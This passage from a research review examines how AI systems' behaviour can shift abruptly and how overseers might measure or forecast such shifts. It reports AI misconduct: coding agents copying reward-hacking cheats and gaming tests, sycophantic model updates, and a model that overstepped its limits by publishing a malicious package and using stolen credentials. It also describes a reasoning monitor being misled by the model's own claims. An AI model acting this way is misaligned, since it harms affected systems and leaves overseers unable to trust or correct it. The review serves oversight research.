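where m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, h is the model's own leaning, and β is how strongly it follows the majority. In a nearly even group with no leaning, β is the feedback gain, because a small majority of m becomes an expected majority of βm once everyone has chosen again. The group can have two stable states only if β is above 1 and the leaning is small. For β = 2, the leaning has to be weaker than 0.27 in either direction.

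To test for hysteresis, the team added stubborn agents that always supported one side and later removed them. On the choice between gender self-identification and classification by biological sex, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of a group of Gemma models, and the group kept its new opinion after the agents left. On renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the two-state region for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 30% for GPT-5-mini.

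The same equation shows how a gradual drift in every agent could make a group switch suddenly. Suppose β is 2 and the leaning moves slowly from 0.27 in favour of A to 0.27 in favour of B. The group's support for A falls only from about 99% to 85%, because each agent keeps following the majority. Slightly more drift removes that stable state, and support drops to about 1%. An overseer could detect the drift much earlier by testing agents individually, showing each one an evenly split group. The agents would pick A 74% of the time at the start and 26% just before the group switched to B.

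This is a calculation, because De Marzo and colleagues kept each model fixed and changed only the group around it. Their agents also had no memory and couldn't see their own previous opinion, so the majority view was almost the only information they had. Agents with instructions and a job may conform less. Stating an opinion is also easier than acting on it.

The size of the minority needed to tip a group varies widely. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents that had settled on one of two words, using choice probabilities extracted from four language models. They then replaced some agents with ones that always used the other word. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, the median share needed to overturn the convention was 3% when they replaced the best-connected agents, 16% when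 they chose agents at random and 35% when they replaced the least connected. They also cite earlier experiments in which the critical share ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model, so an overseer can't assume that a habit is harmless just because only a tenth of the agents have it.

### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured the spread of an action rather than an opinion. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest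 work.

One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, which makes it a direct test for a threshold:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the rise comes with the first cheat, so cheating doesn't need a critical mass to spread. In a team of four, three teammates see each accepted cheat. If each becomes 77 percentage points more likely to cheat, as GPT-4.1 did, one cheat leads to about 2.3 more in the next round. An overseer who waited for cheating to become common would have almost no time to act.

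Cheating spread more slowly in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no submission carried a label. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Among the rest, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%.

We can't tell from these network figures whether the gain was above 1. A gain of 1.4 with no fresh cheating would give 11%, 15%, 22% and 30%. A gain of 0.75 with 11 percentage points of fresh cheating each round would give 11%, 19%, 25% and 30%. In the first case, cheating would keep spreading until few honest agents were left, while in the second it would level off at 44%. We know there was some fresh cheating because, in a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail,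 with no cheat to copy. More rounds would have helped distinguish the two cases.

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. An agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes a similar pattern for ideas that agents pass on by persuasion. The ideas remained in files after the agents' prompts were cleared, but didn't spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about them.

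How long the cheating lasts depends on what the agents remember. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The models' weights never changed, so the cheating for the most part stopped when the record that had prompted it was gone.

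Models also differ greatly in how readily they copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and found that even small models could pass the habit on to stronger ones. According to Vaid, an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another. The study also found that cheating can lead a system to give more tasks to the agents that cheat. If their work then enters the shared record, the gain rises further. The paper's theoretical analysis gives conditions under which cheating grows, persists or dies out, which correspond to a gain above, at or below 1.

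### Studies that found no threshold

Groups of agents don't usually change suddenly. For *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) ran 1,174 simulations in 16 languages to see what happens as more members of a group receive safety instructions. Ten agents lived in a fictional residential facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive over 15 turns. None, three, five, seven or all of them had instructions to refuse harmful acts and protect others. Fukui used keyword counts to measure "collective pathology" and "dissociation", both of which rise with private thoughts. Collective pathology also rises with sexual content and falls with protective language, while dissociation rises with protective language and falls with sexual content.

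After a small pilot suggested a threshold, Fukui preregistered a test for one. The test compared a straight line with a line that could bend at the point where 50% of agents had safety instructions. To pass, the bent line had to improve the Akaike information criterion, a standard score of fit, by more than 2. It improved the score by 1.5 for pathology and worsened it by 1.9 for dissociation, so neither passed. Both measures changed roughly in proportion to the number of agents with safety instructions. As that number rose, pathology fell in eight languages but stayed level or rose in the other eight.

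This is a useful null result because the sample was large and the criterion was set beforehand. But it tests only for a bend at 50%, and it pools languages that responded differently, so the average could look straight even if each language had its own threshold. The experiment also fixed the share of instructed agents rather than letting a habit spread from a few agents to the rest, which is the process most likely to produce a jump.

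In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave 1,200 simulated people values from an international survey and had them discuss topics such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers. After every conversation, a summary of the discussion and its likely effect on the person's values was added to memory. Only 2% to 7% drifted substantially. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the start, so a tester who measured only the final values could easily have mistaken this failure for drift. The study had about 4,000 two-person conversations, an average of at most seven per person, which is too few to rule out slow drift. Still, a memory that records every discussion doesn't by itself create a high gain in the feedback loop.

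Claims that drift accelerates need measurements from running agents. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) instead uses a simulation of how agents might behave. In it, a stability score fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 later, which suggests positive feedback, but the acceleration may only reflect the simulation's assumptions.

### Training on model-written data

A model that learns from its own text can amplify its preferences even if nobody rewards them. Suppose the file agent's developer repeatedly retrains it on records of its own choices, sampled at a temperature T. Sampling at a temperature below 1 favours the more common choice, and each round of training multiplies the log odds of asking by 1/T, a gain of 1.25 at a temperature of 0.8. After ten rounds, an agent that started out asking 55% of the time would ask 87% of the time, and one that started at 45% would ask only 13%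 of the time. A small drift across 50% before the retraining begins would therefore determine whether the agent ends up usually asking or usually not asking.

Fresh data from people can stop this. Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, analyse a model that chooses among N words and trains on a mixture of its own output and a share b of fresh data in which every word is equally common. Near an even spread of words, the gain is

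(1 − b) / T

and the spread is stable as long as this stays below 1. At a temperature of 0.8, the developer would need more than 20% fresh data. Above the threshold, a few words take over. With 50 words and 0.3% fresh data, the model's settled diversity drops by about 70% at the threshold, and lowering the gain slightly doesn't restore it. Truong and Truong found a similar pattern in a two-layer network with a vocabulary of 50, although its threshold was about 15% higher than the formula predicts.

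They also claim that such a collapse comes without warning, because the usual signals stay finite up to the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with their own mathematics. The fraction of a small deviation that survives each round, (1 − b)/T, reaches 1 at the threshold, so the system should recover more and more slowly as it gets closer. Their measure of diversity could easily miss this slowing, because it is at its maximum when all words are equally common and small deviations barely change it. Tracking the frequencies of individual words should reveal it.

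The exact threshold won't carry over to real language models, because neither the spread of words they start from nor the spread in people's writing is even. Truong and Truong cite work by Shumailov and colleagues in which models trained on their predecessors' output lost diversity after five to nine generations. Developers who save each generation can compare them before release. But counting words may not be enough to detect a change in values, since in Vir and Bhatnagar's experiment a copy of GPT-2 seemed to pick up sycophancy from number sequences alone.

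## Abrupt changes recorded in deployed systems

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users. The update is one of the few sudden changes in a deployed AI system that the developer has explained in detail. Without an explanation, users know only that the system behaves differently. The cause might be new weights, new instructions or an unfamiliar situation, and a warning sign that works for one may not work for the others.

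### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025, and users complained almost at once about its flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

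This update changed the model's weights. OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

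As in the file agent example, changes that are harmless individually can combine in this way. Suppose an honest answer starts with a margin of 1 over a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that margin by 0.4. Tested alone, each change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.6, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

OpenAI tested the combined model, and most of the results looked good. A small group of users tried it and liked it, but OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, so it could miss the same problems as the training. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The only warnings before release came from people. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a discussion channel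 about its sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

The change was also less sudden than it looked, because part of it had happened at least one release earlier. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The version OpenAI restored in April dated from late March, so the rollback didn't undo the earlier part of the shift.

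We don't know whether flattery rose smoothly or abruptly during training, because OpenAI hasn't published measurements from the intermediate checkpoints. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so users would have seen steps either way. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no significant trend across models since 2024, although every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. Because the study compared different models, it could easily have missed a rise and fall within one model's updates.

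### Grok's instructions in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, began to praise Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, traced the cause to about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. xAI said that a software update had accidentally restored outdated instructions, which were active for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). In the same statement, xAI described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model" (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025).

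xAI found the harmful instructions by removing parts of the text and observing how Grok's replies changed. Three lines mattered most. They told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok favour engagement over its core values in some circumstances. They also made it reinforce any leaning that users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech.

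If this account is right, comparing Grok's weights before and after the change would have shown no difference, but testing the whole system with the new instructions could have revealed the problem within minutes. Tallam's edit to an agent's self-description had a similarly immediate effect.

However, this account comes from the company responsible, and it doesn't rule out the model's weights as part of the cause. Instructions can only bring out behaviour that the weights make possible, and another model might have refused to follow the same instructions as far. The accidental update also wasn't the only recent change. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had updated Grok's public instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI's explanation doesn't include the rates of offensive replies needed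 to separate the effects of the two changes.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The clearest real case of a reversed choice concerns arithmetic. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, with an instruction to think step by step and then answer yes or no. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

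The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tested 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime) and found that the March version nearly always labelled them prime, while the June version nearly always labelled them composite. In their view, both versions were mostly guessing, and the default guess had changed.

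Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. Their results work out as follows:

| GPT-4 version | Primes identified correctly | Composites identified correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version clearly had a new default answer. The March version did better on composites than Narayanan and Kapoor's test suggests, possibly because the two tests used different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5, so a model could get close to 70% of them right from the last digit alone.

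A very small internal change could have produced the collapse, because Chen and colleagues ran their test at a temperature of 0.1. If the model chose only between "yes" and "no", with the same logit margin for every prime, a shift in that margin from 0.37 to −0.37 would be enough to lower its score from 97.6% to 2.4%. At a temperature of 1, the same shift would have lowered the score only from 59% to 41%.

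The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning. Its average answer was about 4 characters long, compared with 638 in March. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction to think step by step, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so most of the overall drop depended on that instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the short answers, but argued that the long ones had mostly listed possible divisors without checking them. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of the March answers and found the logic mostly sound. Eight answers are too few to settle the disagreement, but both sides agree that the model's behaviour changed a great deal.

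Some of the other changes are more closely related to values than the change in arithmetic. The share of opinion-survey questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 23.4%, and the share of sensitive questions it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. The share of its programs that ran as written also dropped, from 52% to 10%, but this apparent decline came largely from strict scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the newer version was adding explanatory text around its code, and that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

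A similar reversal appeared in 2025. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in mid-August and early October. In August the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones, and in October it showed roughly ten times as many positive as negative. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two dates, so a difference in the testing is a less likely explanation. But as with the prime numbers, we can't tell from two measurements whether the model changed in one update or several.

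### A startling act without any drift

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each test gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a secret from another machine. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

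In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.

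The model's weights had not changed between its ordinary tests and this one, but its situation had. The exercise mixed signs that it was a simulation with signs that it was real, and had no solution within its intended limits. Anthropic had never tested that combination, and its audits before release had not revealed that misbehaviour this severe was possible.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic (2026) revised this view, finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued the task recklessly. When the company re-ran Mythos 5 from points within the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

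These faults could still have built up gradually during the model's original training, so Anthropic looked for signs of that. It found milder forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. Training doesn't seem to have steadily strengthened the tendency, although Anthropic is unsure how closely the mild form relates to the severe one.

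Better monitoring of the model's reasoning might not have helped. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because it relied on the model's written claims that everything was simulated. The same monitor flagged about half of the actions when the written reasoning was removed. The incidents also went unnoticed for months. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, and Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed a fourth incident from January.

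If the file agent one day deleted an entire archive, its developer could check for this kind of cause by giving the original release the same job. If the original also deleted the archive, the agent probably had that disposition from the start, and repeated checks on ordinary folders would not have shown a trend.

### Systems that update continually

None of these cases involved a system whose weights were changing continually, and there appears to be no public record of a sudden change in such a system. The closest case is Cursor's Composer, which began to ask questions instead of making edits. Jackson and colleagues describe a second fault in the same training process. The team had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded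 examples did not receive a bad score. The team fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

Neither fault shows how abruptly a deployed model can pick up an unintended strategy, because the team's written account doesn't state how many checkpoints either change took. The figures Cursor reports for Tab, its other continually trained model, also don't show how quickly it changed, because they compare only the start and end of the process. Cursor reports that the new version makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accept them 28% more often.

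The lack of recorded sudden changes is weak evidence that continual updating is safe, because few products use it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that most developers discard the experience a model accumulates in use.

### How much outsiders can see

Companies also change models without announcing it. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly requests to 189 online model services from ten providers for more than four months. They detected 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services. All but three of the changes affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they couldn't share details.

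Detection methods are getting cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that searches for inputs on which a model is close to switching between answers, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter its output sharply. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and the researchers tried it on 131 services. But an alarm shows only that something changed, and the cause could be a compressed copy of the same model, a new safety update or a real shift in priorities.

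Official documents may not settle the question either. *Silent Updates* (2026), which examines whether companies' disclosures let outsiders tell when a model has changed, warns that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one people are using. OpenAI has admitted to a milder version of this problem. It didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and its release notes didn't adequately describe what had changed.

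The public record is also biased towards abrupt changes. Users notice a chatbot that starts to flatter them over a weekend, and journalists write about one that praises Hitler. A model that became slightly more flattering every month for two years would probably attract much less attention, and so would an update that changed nothing important. The recorded cases therefore show that abrupt changes happen in deployed systems, but we can't use them to estimate what share of changes are abrupt. To make that estimate possible, companies would have to publish the same measurements for every update.

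## Measuring how close a model is to changing its behaviour

To get warning of a sudden change in behaviour, an overseer has to measure something that changes while the behaviour stays the same. The margin is a natural choice when the model is choosing between two options. The file agent's margin shrank for 20 weeks before the agent stopped asking.

### Margins and repeated sampling

A developer with access to the model's scores can measure the margin directly, using the same requests for every version. The margin is steadier than either score alone because subtracting one score from the other cancels the movement they share. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found a correlation of 0.979 between the average scores of words that signal refusal and those of words that signal compliance. Both averages follow the overall scale of the model's scores, so they move together.

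Measuring only one of the two scores can be misleading. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a model fine-tuned on harmless data kept its internal signal for refusing, but its signal for complying rose earlier and higher than before, so the margin never favoured refusal. Copying the original model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the margin.

For longer answers, testers can compare the probabilities a model gives to two fixed texts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) did this with 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers and three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice. In 149 of the 150 comparisons, fine-tuning had shifted the probabilities towards the misaligned answer. The test used fully fine-tuned models that already misbehaved in 27% to 35% of their answers, so it doesn't establish that the shift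 comes before the misbehaviour.

Testers who can't see the scores can estimate the margin from the violation rate P, if they know the temperature:

m = T ln((1 − P) / P)

A straight line through two such estimates gives a date for the reversal, but sampling error makes the date uncertain. If a developer ran the file agent 1,000 times in week 10 and another 1,000 times in week 15, at a temperature of 1, the line would put the reversal at week 20, give or take about a week and a half. If the runs were in weeks 5 and 10, when there are fewer violations to count, the uncertainty would be about seven weeks either way. A developer who reads the scores directly avoids this sampling error.

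If the testers see no violations at all, they can still put a limit on the rate. With a true rate p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 1,000 clean trials leave room for a rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 violations a day among a million requests. If every request has the same margin, the result also means that the margin is at least

T ln(n / 3)

For 1,000 trials, that is 5.8 at a temperature of 1, and the file agent would take more than 14 weeks to lose that much. At a temperature of 0.1 it is 0.58, which the agent would lose in a week and a half.

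The margin doesn't always fall before behaviour changes. *GradShield* (2026) tracked the score for "I", which often opens a refusal, minus the score for "Sure". In all three models tested, this difference began to fall at the same time as harmful compliance began to rise. An average over many requests can behave this way because the model's responses to the requests with the smallest margins may reverse almost immediately. The margins of individual requests would be more informative.

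### Dilemmas near the boundary

Most ordinary requests are poor tests of drift because their margins are too large. One week of drift lowers the file agent's margin from 8 to 7.6 and raises the expected number of violations in 1,000 trials from 0.34 to 0.50, which is too small a change to notice. If a dilemma starts with a margin of zero, the same drift raises the expected number from 500 to 599, which is far more than chance would explain.

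A developer can build such dilemmas by varying one feature of a request until the choice changes. For the file agent, the feature could be the number of days since anyone last opened the file. Suppose the released version asks before deleting anything opened in the last 90 days and deletes other files without asking. If later versions switch at 80, 70 and then 60 days, the boundary is moving towards files in current use, even though the agent still asks about every file opened yesterday.

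This test also works at a temperature of zero, where repeated sampling gives almost no information. The developer can find the switching point among 1,000 possible days with ten questions by halving the range each time. The method assumes the agent switches only once along the scale, so it is worth checking this with a few extra questions away from the switching point.

Updates will also move individual boundaries at random. If 100 independent dilemmas are evenly balanced and an update has no overall direction, about 50 should tip each way, give or take five. If 65 tip towards deleting, the agent's priorities have probably shifted. The developer has to keep the dilemmas out of the training data and replace those that have moved far from the boundary.

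Running the whole set after every update could be expensive for outsiders, but they could use the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* to decide when to run it. The method requests a single token of output and compares average log probabilities over time. This can detect one step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. It works only if the provider returns log probabilities, and it can't distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one.

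### The smallest push that reverses a choice

Testers can also push the model towards the unwanted choice and record how hard they have to push. With steering, they raise the strength α along a direction linked to the behaviour until the choice reverses. If each unit of α lowers the margin by k, the smallest push is

α* = m / k

A shrinking α* would mean the model is getting closer to the boundary if k stayed constant and the margin responded steadily to steering. But k may change between versions, and Bianco and Shiller's experiment showed that the margin doesn't always respond steadily. Testers should therefore record the whole curve at several layers and compare it with the curves produced by steering in random directions.

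Adding memories is an easier way to push a model, because testers don't need access to the weights. They could add notes such as "owner finds permission requests annoying" to the file agent's prompt until it stops asking for permission. If each note lowers the margin by 0.3, it would take 27 notes in week 0, 14 in week 10 and 7 in week 15. The count would be much less useful for a model that reacts strongly to the first few notes and hardly at all to the rest.

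The most revealing test may be to train a copy of the model further and then discard it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a coding model on programming tasks with faulty tests. The model learned to pass the tests without solving the problems, an example of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how reward is awarded to earn more of it). The researchers then switched to sound tests, and cheating fell from 40% to 3%. When they brought the faulty tests back, cheating returned to 25% within 22 training steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. An ordinary evaluation before the faulty tests returned would not have shown how little retraining it took to bring the cheating back.

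That experiment measured how easily an old habit returns, not how the push needed to change behaviour shrinks as a first failure approaches. The amount of training also needs to be measured in small steps. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ten harmful examples were enough to rapidly damage the internal structure behind refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. A tester who counted in tens of examples could not tell a sturdy version of such a model from a fragile one. VISAGE changes the weights at random, so it can miss the direction in which training will move them.

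All these searches can mislead. They may find a failure so rare that it would never occur in use, or miss a common one by looking in the wrong place. Jones and colleagues make both points about optimising for bad behaviour in general.

### Monitoring known directions

A developer who already knows a relevant direction inside the model can follow it without pushing anything. After each update, the developer runs the same prompts in fresh conversations, averages the activations h, and calculates

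d = ⟨h − h₀, v⟩ / ‖v‖

where v is the direction and h₀ is the average for the approved version. For example, v could be the Assistant Axis. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Lu and colleagues watched Llama 3.3 70B move away from the assistant's end of that axis before it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's toxic persona feature is even more promising as a warning, because it responded to shares of bad data too small to change the model's answers.

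In ordinary chats, Lu and colleagues' main persona directions accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects mostly the subject and wording of the answers, but it could also include a change in priorities.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests monitoring the mechanisms behind safe behaviour directly. If researchers knew the 50 features that implement refusal, they could check those features after every batch of updates instead of sampling from an enormous range of prompts. Regulators could also limit how far a system may move from its tested state before it needs a new evaluation. Checking the refusal features alone may not be enough. In the fine-tuned model in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the refusal signal survived while a competing signal took over, so a useful monitor would have to track both.

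Directions can also become outdated. According to Barez and colleagues, a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) is less accurate at other checkpoints because the model may organise the same information differently. Feature directions can keep drifting even after their meaning has settled. The monitor gives no error when this happens, so a flat reading may mean that the model is stable or that the direction no longer tracks anything.

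Developers can check whether an old direction still works by steering each new version of the model along it. If steering no longer has its usual effect, they need to recompute the direction. But if they also reset the baseline each time, they will miss slow drift. It would be better to keep the original measurements and report them alongside the new ones.

### Forecasting rare failures at deployment scale

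Even a well-designed test covers far fewer requests than a deployed model receives. Jones and colleagues' forecasts bridge this gap by extrapolating from the queries most likely to produce the bad behaviour. Let Q(n) be the probability of bad behaviour that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, they find that it roughly follows

ln(1 / Q(n)) = A n^(−c)

where A and c are constants fitted to the ten worst queries in the test. The left side then shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

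Suppose one file-agent request in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of an unapproved deletion, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The left side is 6.9 for the first and 4.6 for the second, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold step. The forecast continues like this:

| Requests | Chance of violation for the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
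| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

A developer who looked only at the average might consider the agent safe, but the forecast suggests that some users will make requests on which it fails about a quarter of the time.

Across all misuse tests of the worst query, including those using as few as 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 86% of forecasts from 900 queries. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler alternative. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

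In the tests of power-seeking and similar choices, the most relevant cases are those where the bad option never exceeded 50% in the small test. In those cases, the forecasts of the worst probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the alternative. This advantage is much smaller than in the full set of tests.

Jones and colleagues suggest using the highest probability seen so far as a live measure of how close a deployed model is to misbehaving. To track a drifting agent, the developer would repeat the test after each update and check whether the whole forecast had risen. The results depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be the worst, so some of the change between updates will be noise.

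Some failures are too rare to estimate by sampling, even on the worst queries. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate them by giving a model the opening of a line of reasoning that leads to cheating. It then multiplied the resulting rate of cheating by the ratio of two probabilities: that the model would write that opening itself, and that the opening's source would. Early in training, the estimate was about three in a billion when the true rate was about three in 10,000. Most early cheating involved no reasoning about cheating, so the method missed it.

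The trend in these estimates over the first few checkpoints still perfectly separated the six types of cheating that later exceeded 10% from ten cases that did not. But EleutherAI considers this test too easy, because it mostly compared a model trained to cheat with models trained on something else.

### Predicting reward hacking

Researchers have done more to forecast reward hacking during training than any other bad behaviour. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reported that more capable agents sometimes switched abruptly, with "little prior warning", to strategies that raised the reward but harmed the real goal. Several studies from 2026 look for warning signs.

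In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) trained models of about GPT-2's size and compared their answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints. A step between checkpoints counted as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while a Claude judge's score fell. A statistical model then predicted these cases from measurements at the earlier checkpoint, such as the two scores, the answer's length and how far the trained model had moved from its starting point.

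The predictions had a ROC-AUC of 0.82, which means that if you pick at random one case that turned into reward hacking and one that didn't, the first has the higher predicted risk 82% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The score measures only ranking, so it doesn't depend on the developer's threshold for raising an alarm or on how rare the behaviour is.

In Abahana's test, 6.6% of cases were reward hacking. The reported rates imply 180 alarms, of which 30 were correct and 150 were false. Eight cases of reward hacking were missed. A developer who stopped training at each alarm would stop unnecessarily five times out of six.

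The predictor's score may also be too high. Abahana divided the cases at random, so the same prompts and training runs appeared in the data used to build the predictor and the data used to test it. The inputs also included the judge's earlier score. An answer that got an unusually high score by luck will tend to score lower next time, and this alone would make some "reward hacking" predictable.

Beigi and colleagues found clearer evidence that an indicator can rise before behaviour changes. At each checkpoint, they gave the model the same set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. They tracked the share of cases in which the model showed a clear understanding of all three. This share passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before sustained cheating began.

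The indicator also helped to distinguish between checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time. Twenty steps later, those with a high score cheated 37% of the time, compared with 5% for those with a low score. But the researchers call the 0.35 level descriptive, and they knew which three flaws to ask about. When they switched to sound tests, the score stayed at about 0.73 while cheating nearly stopped. An overseer might call that a false alarm, although the cheating soon returned when the researchers brought back the faulty tests.

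A model's current rate of bad behaviour can be a poor guide to how soon that behaviour will become common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that models which cheated more at the start of training sometimes took much longer to cheat in half of their answers than models which cheated less. The order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task all affected the timing. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) found that a loophole's early growth correlated at −0.33 with the model's initial propensity to use it. Two file agents with the same margin could therefore be at very different distances from a reversal if their feedback differs.

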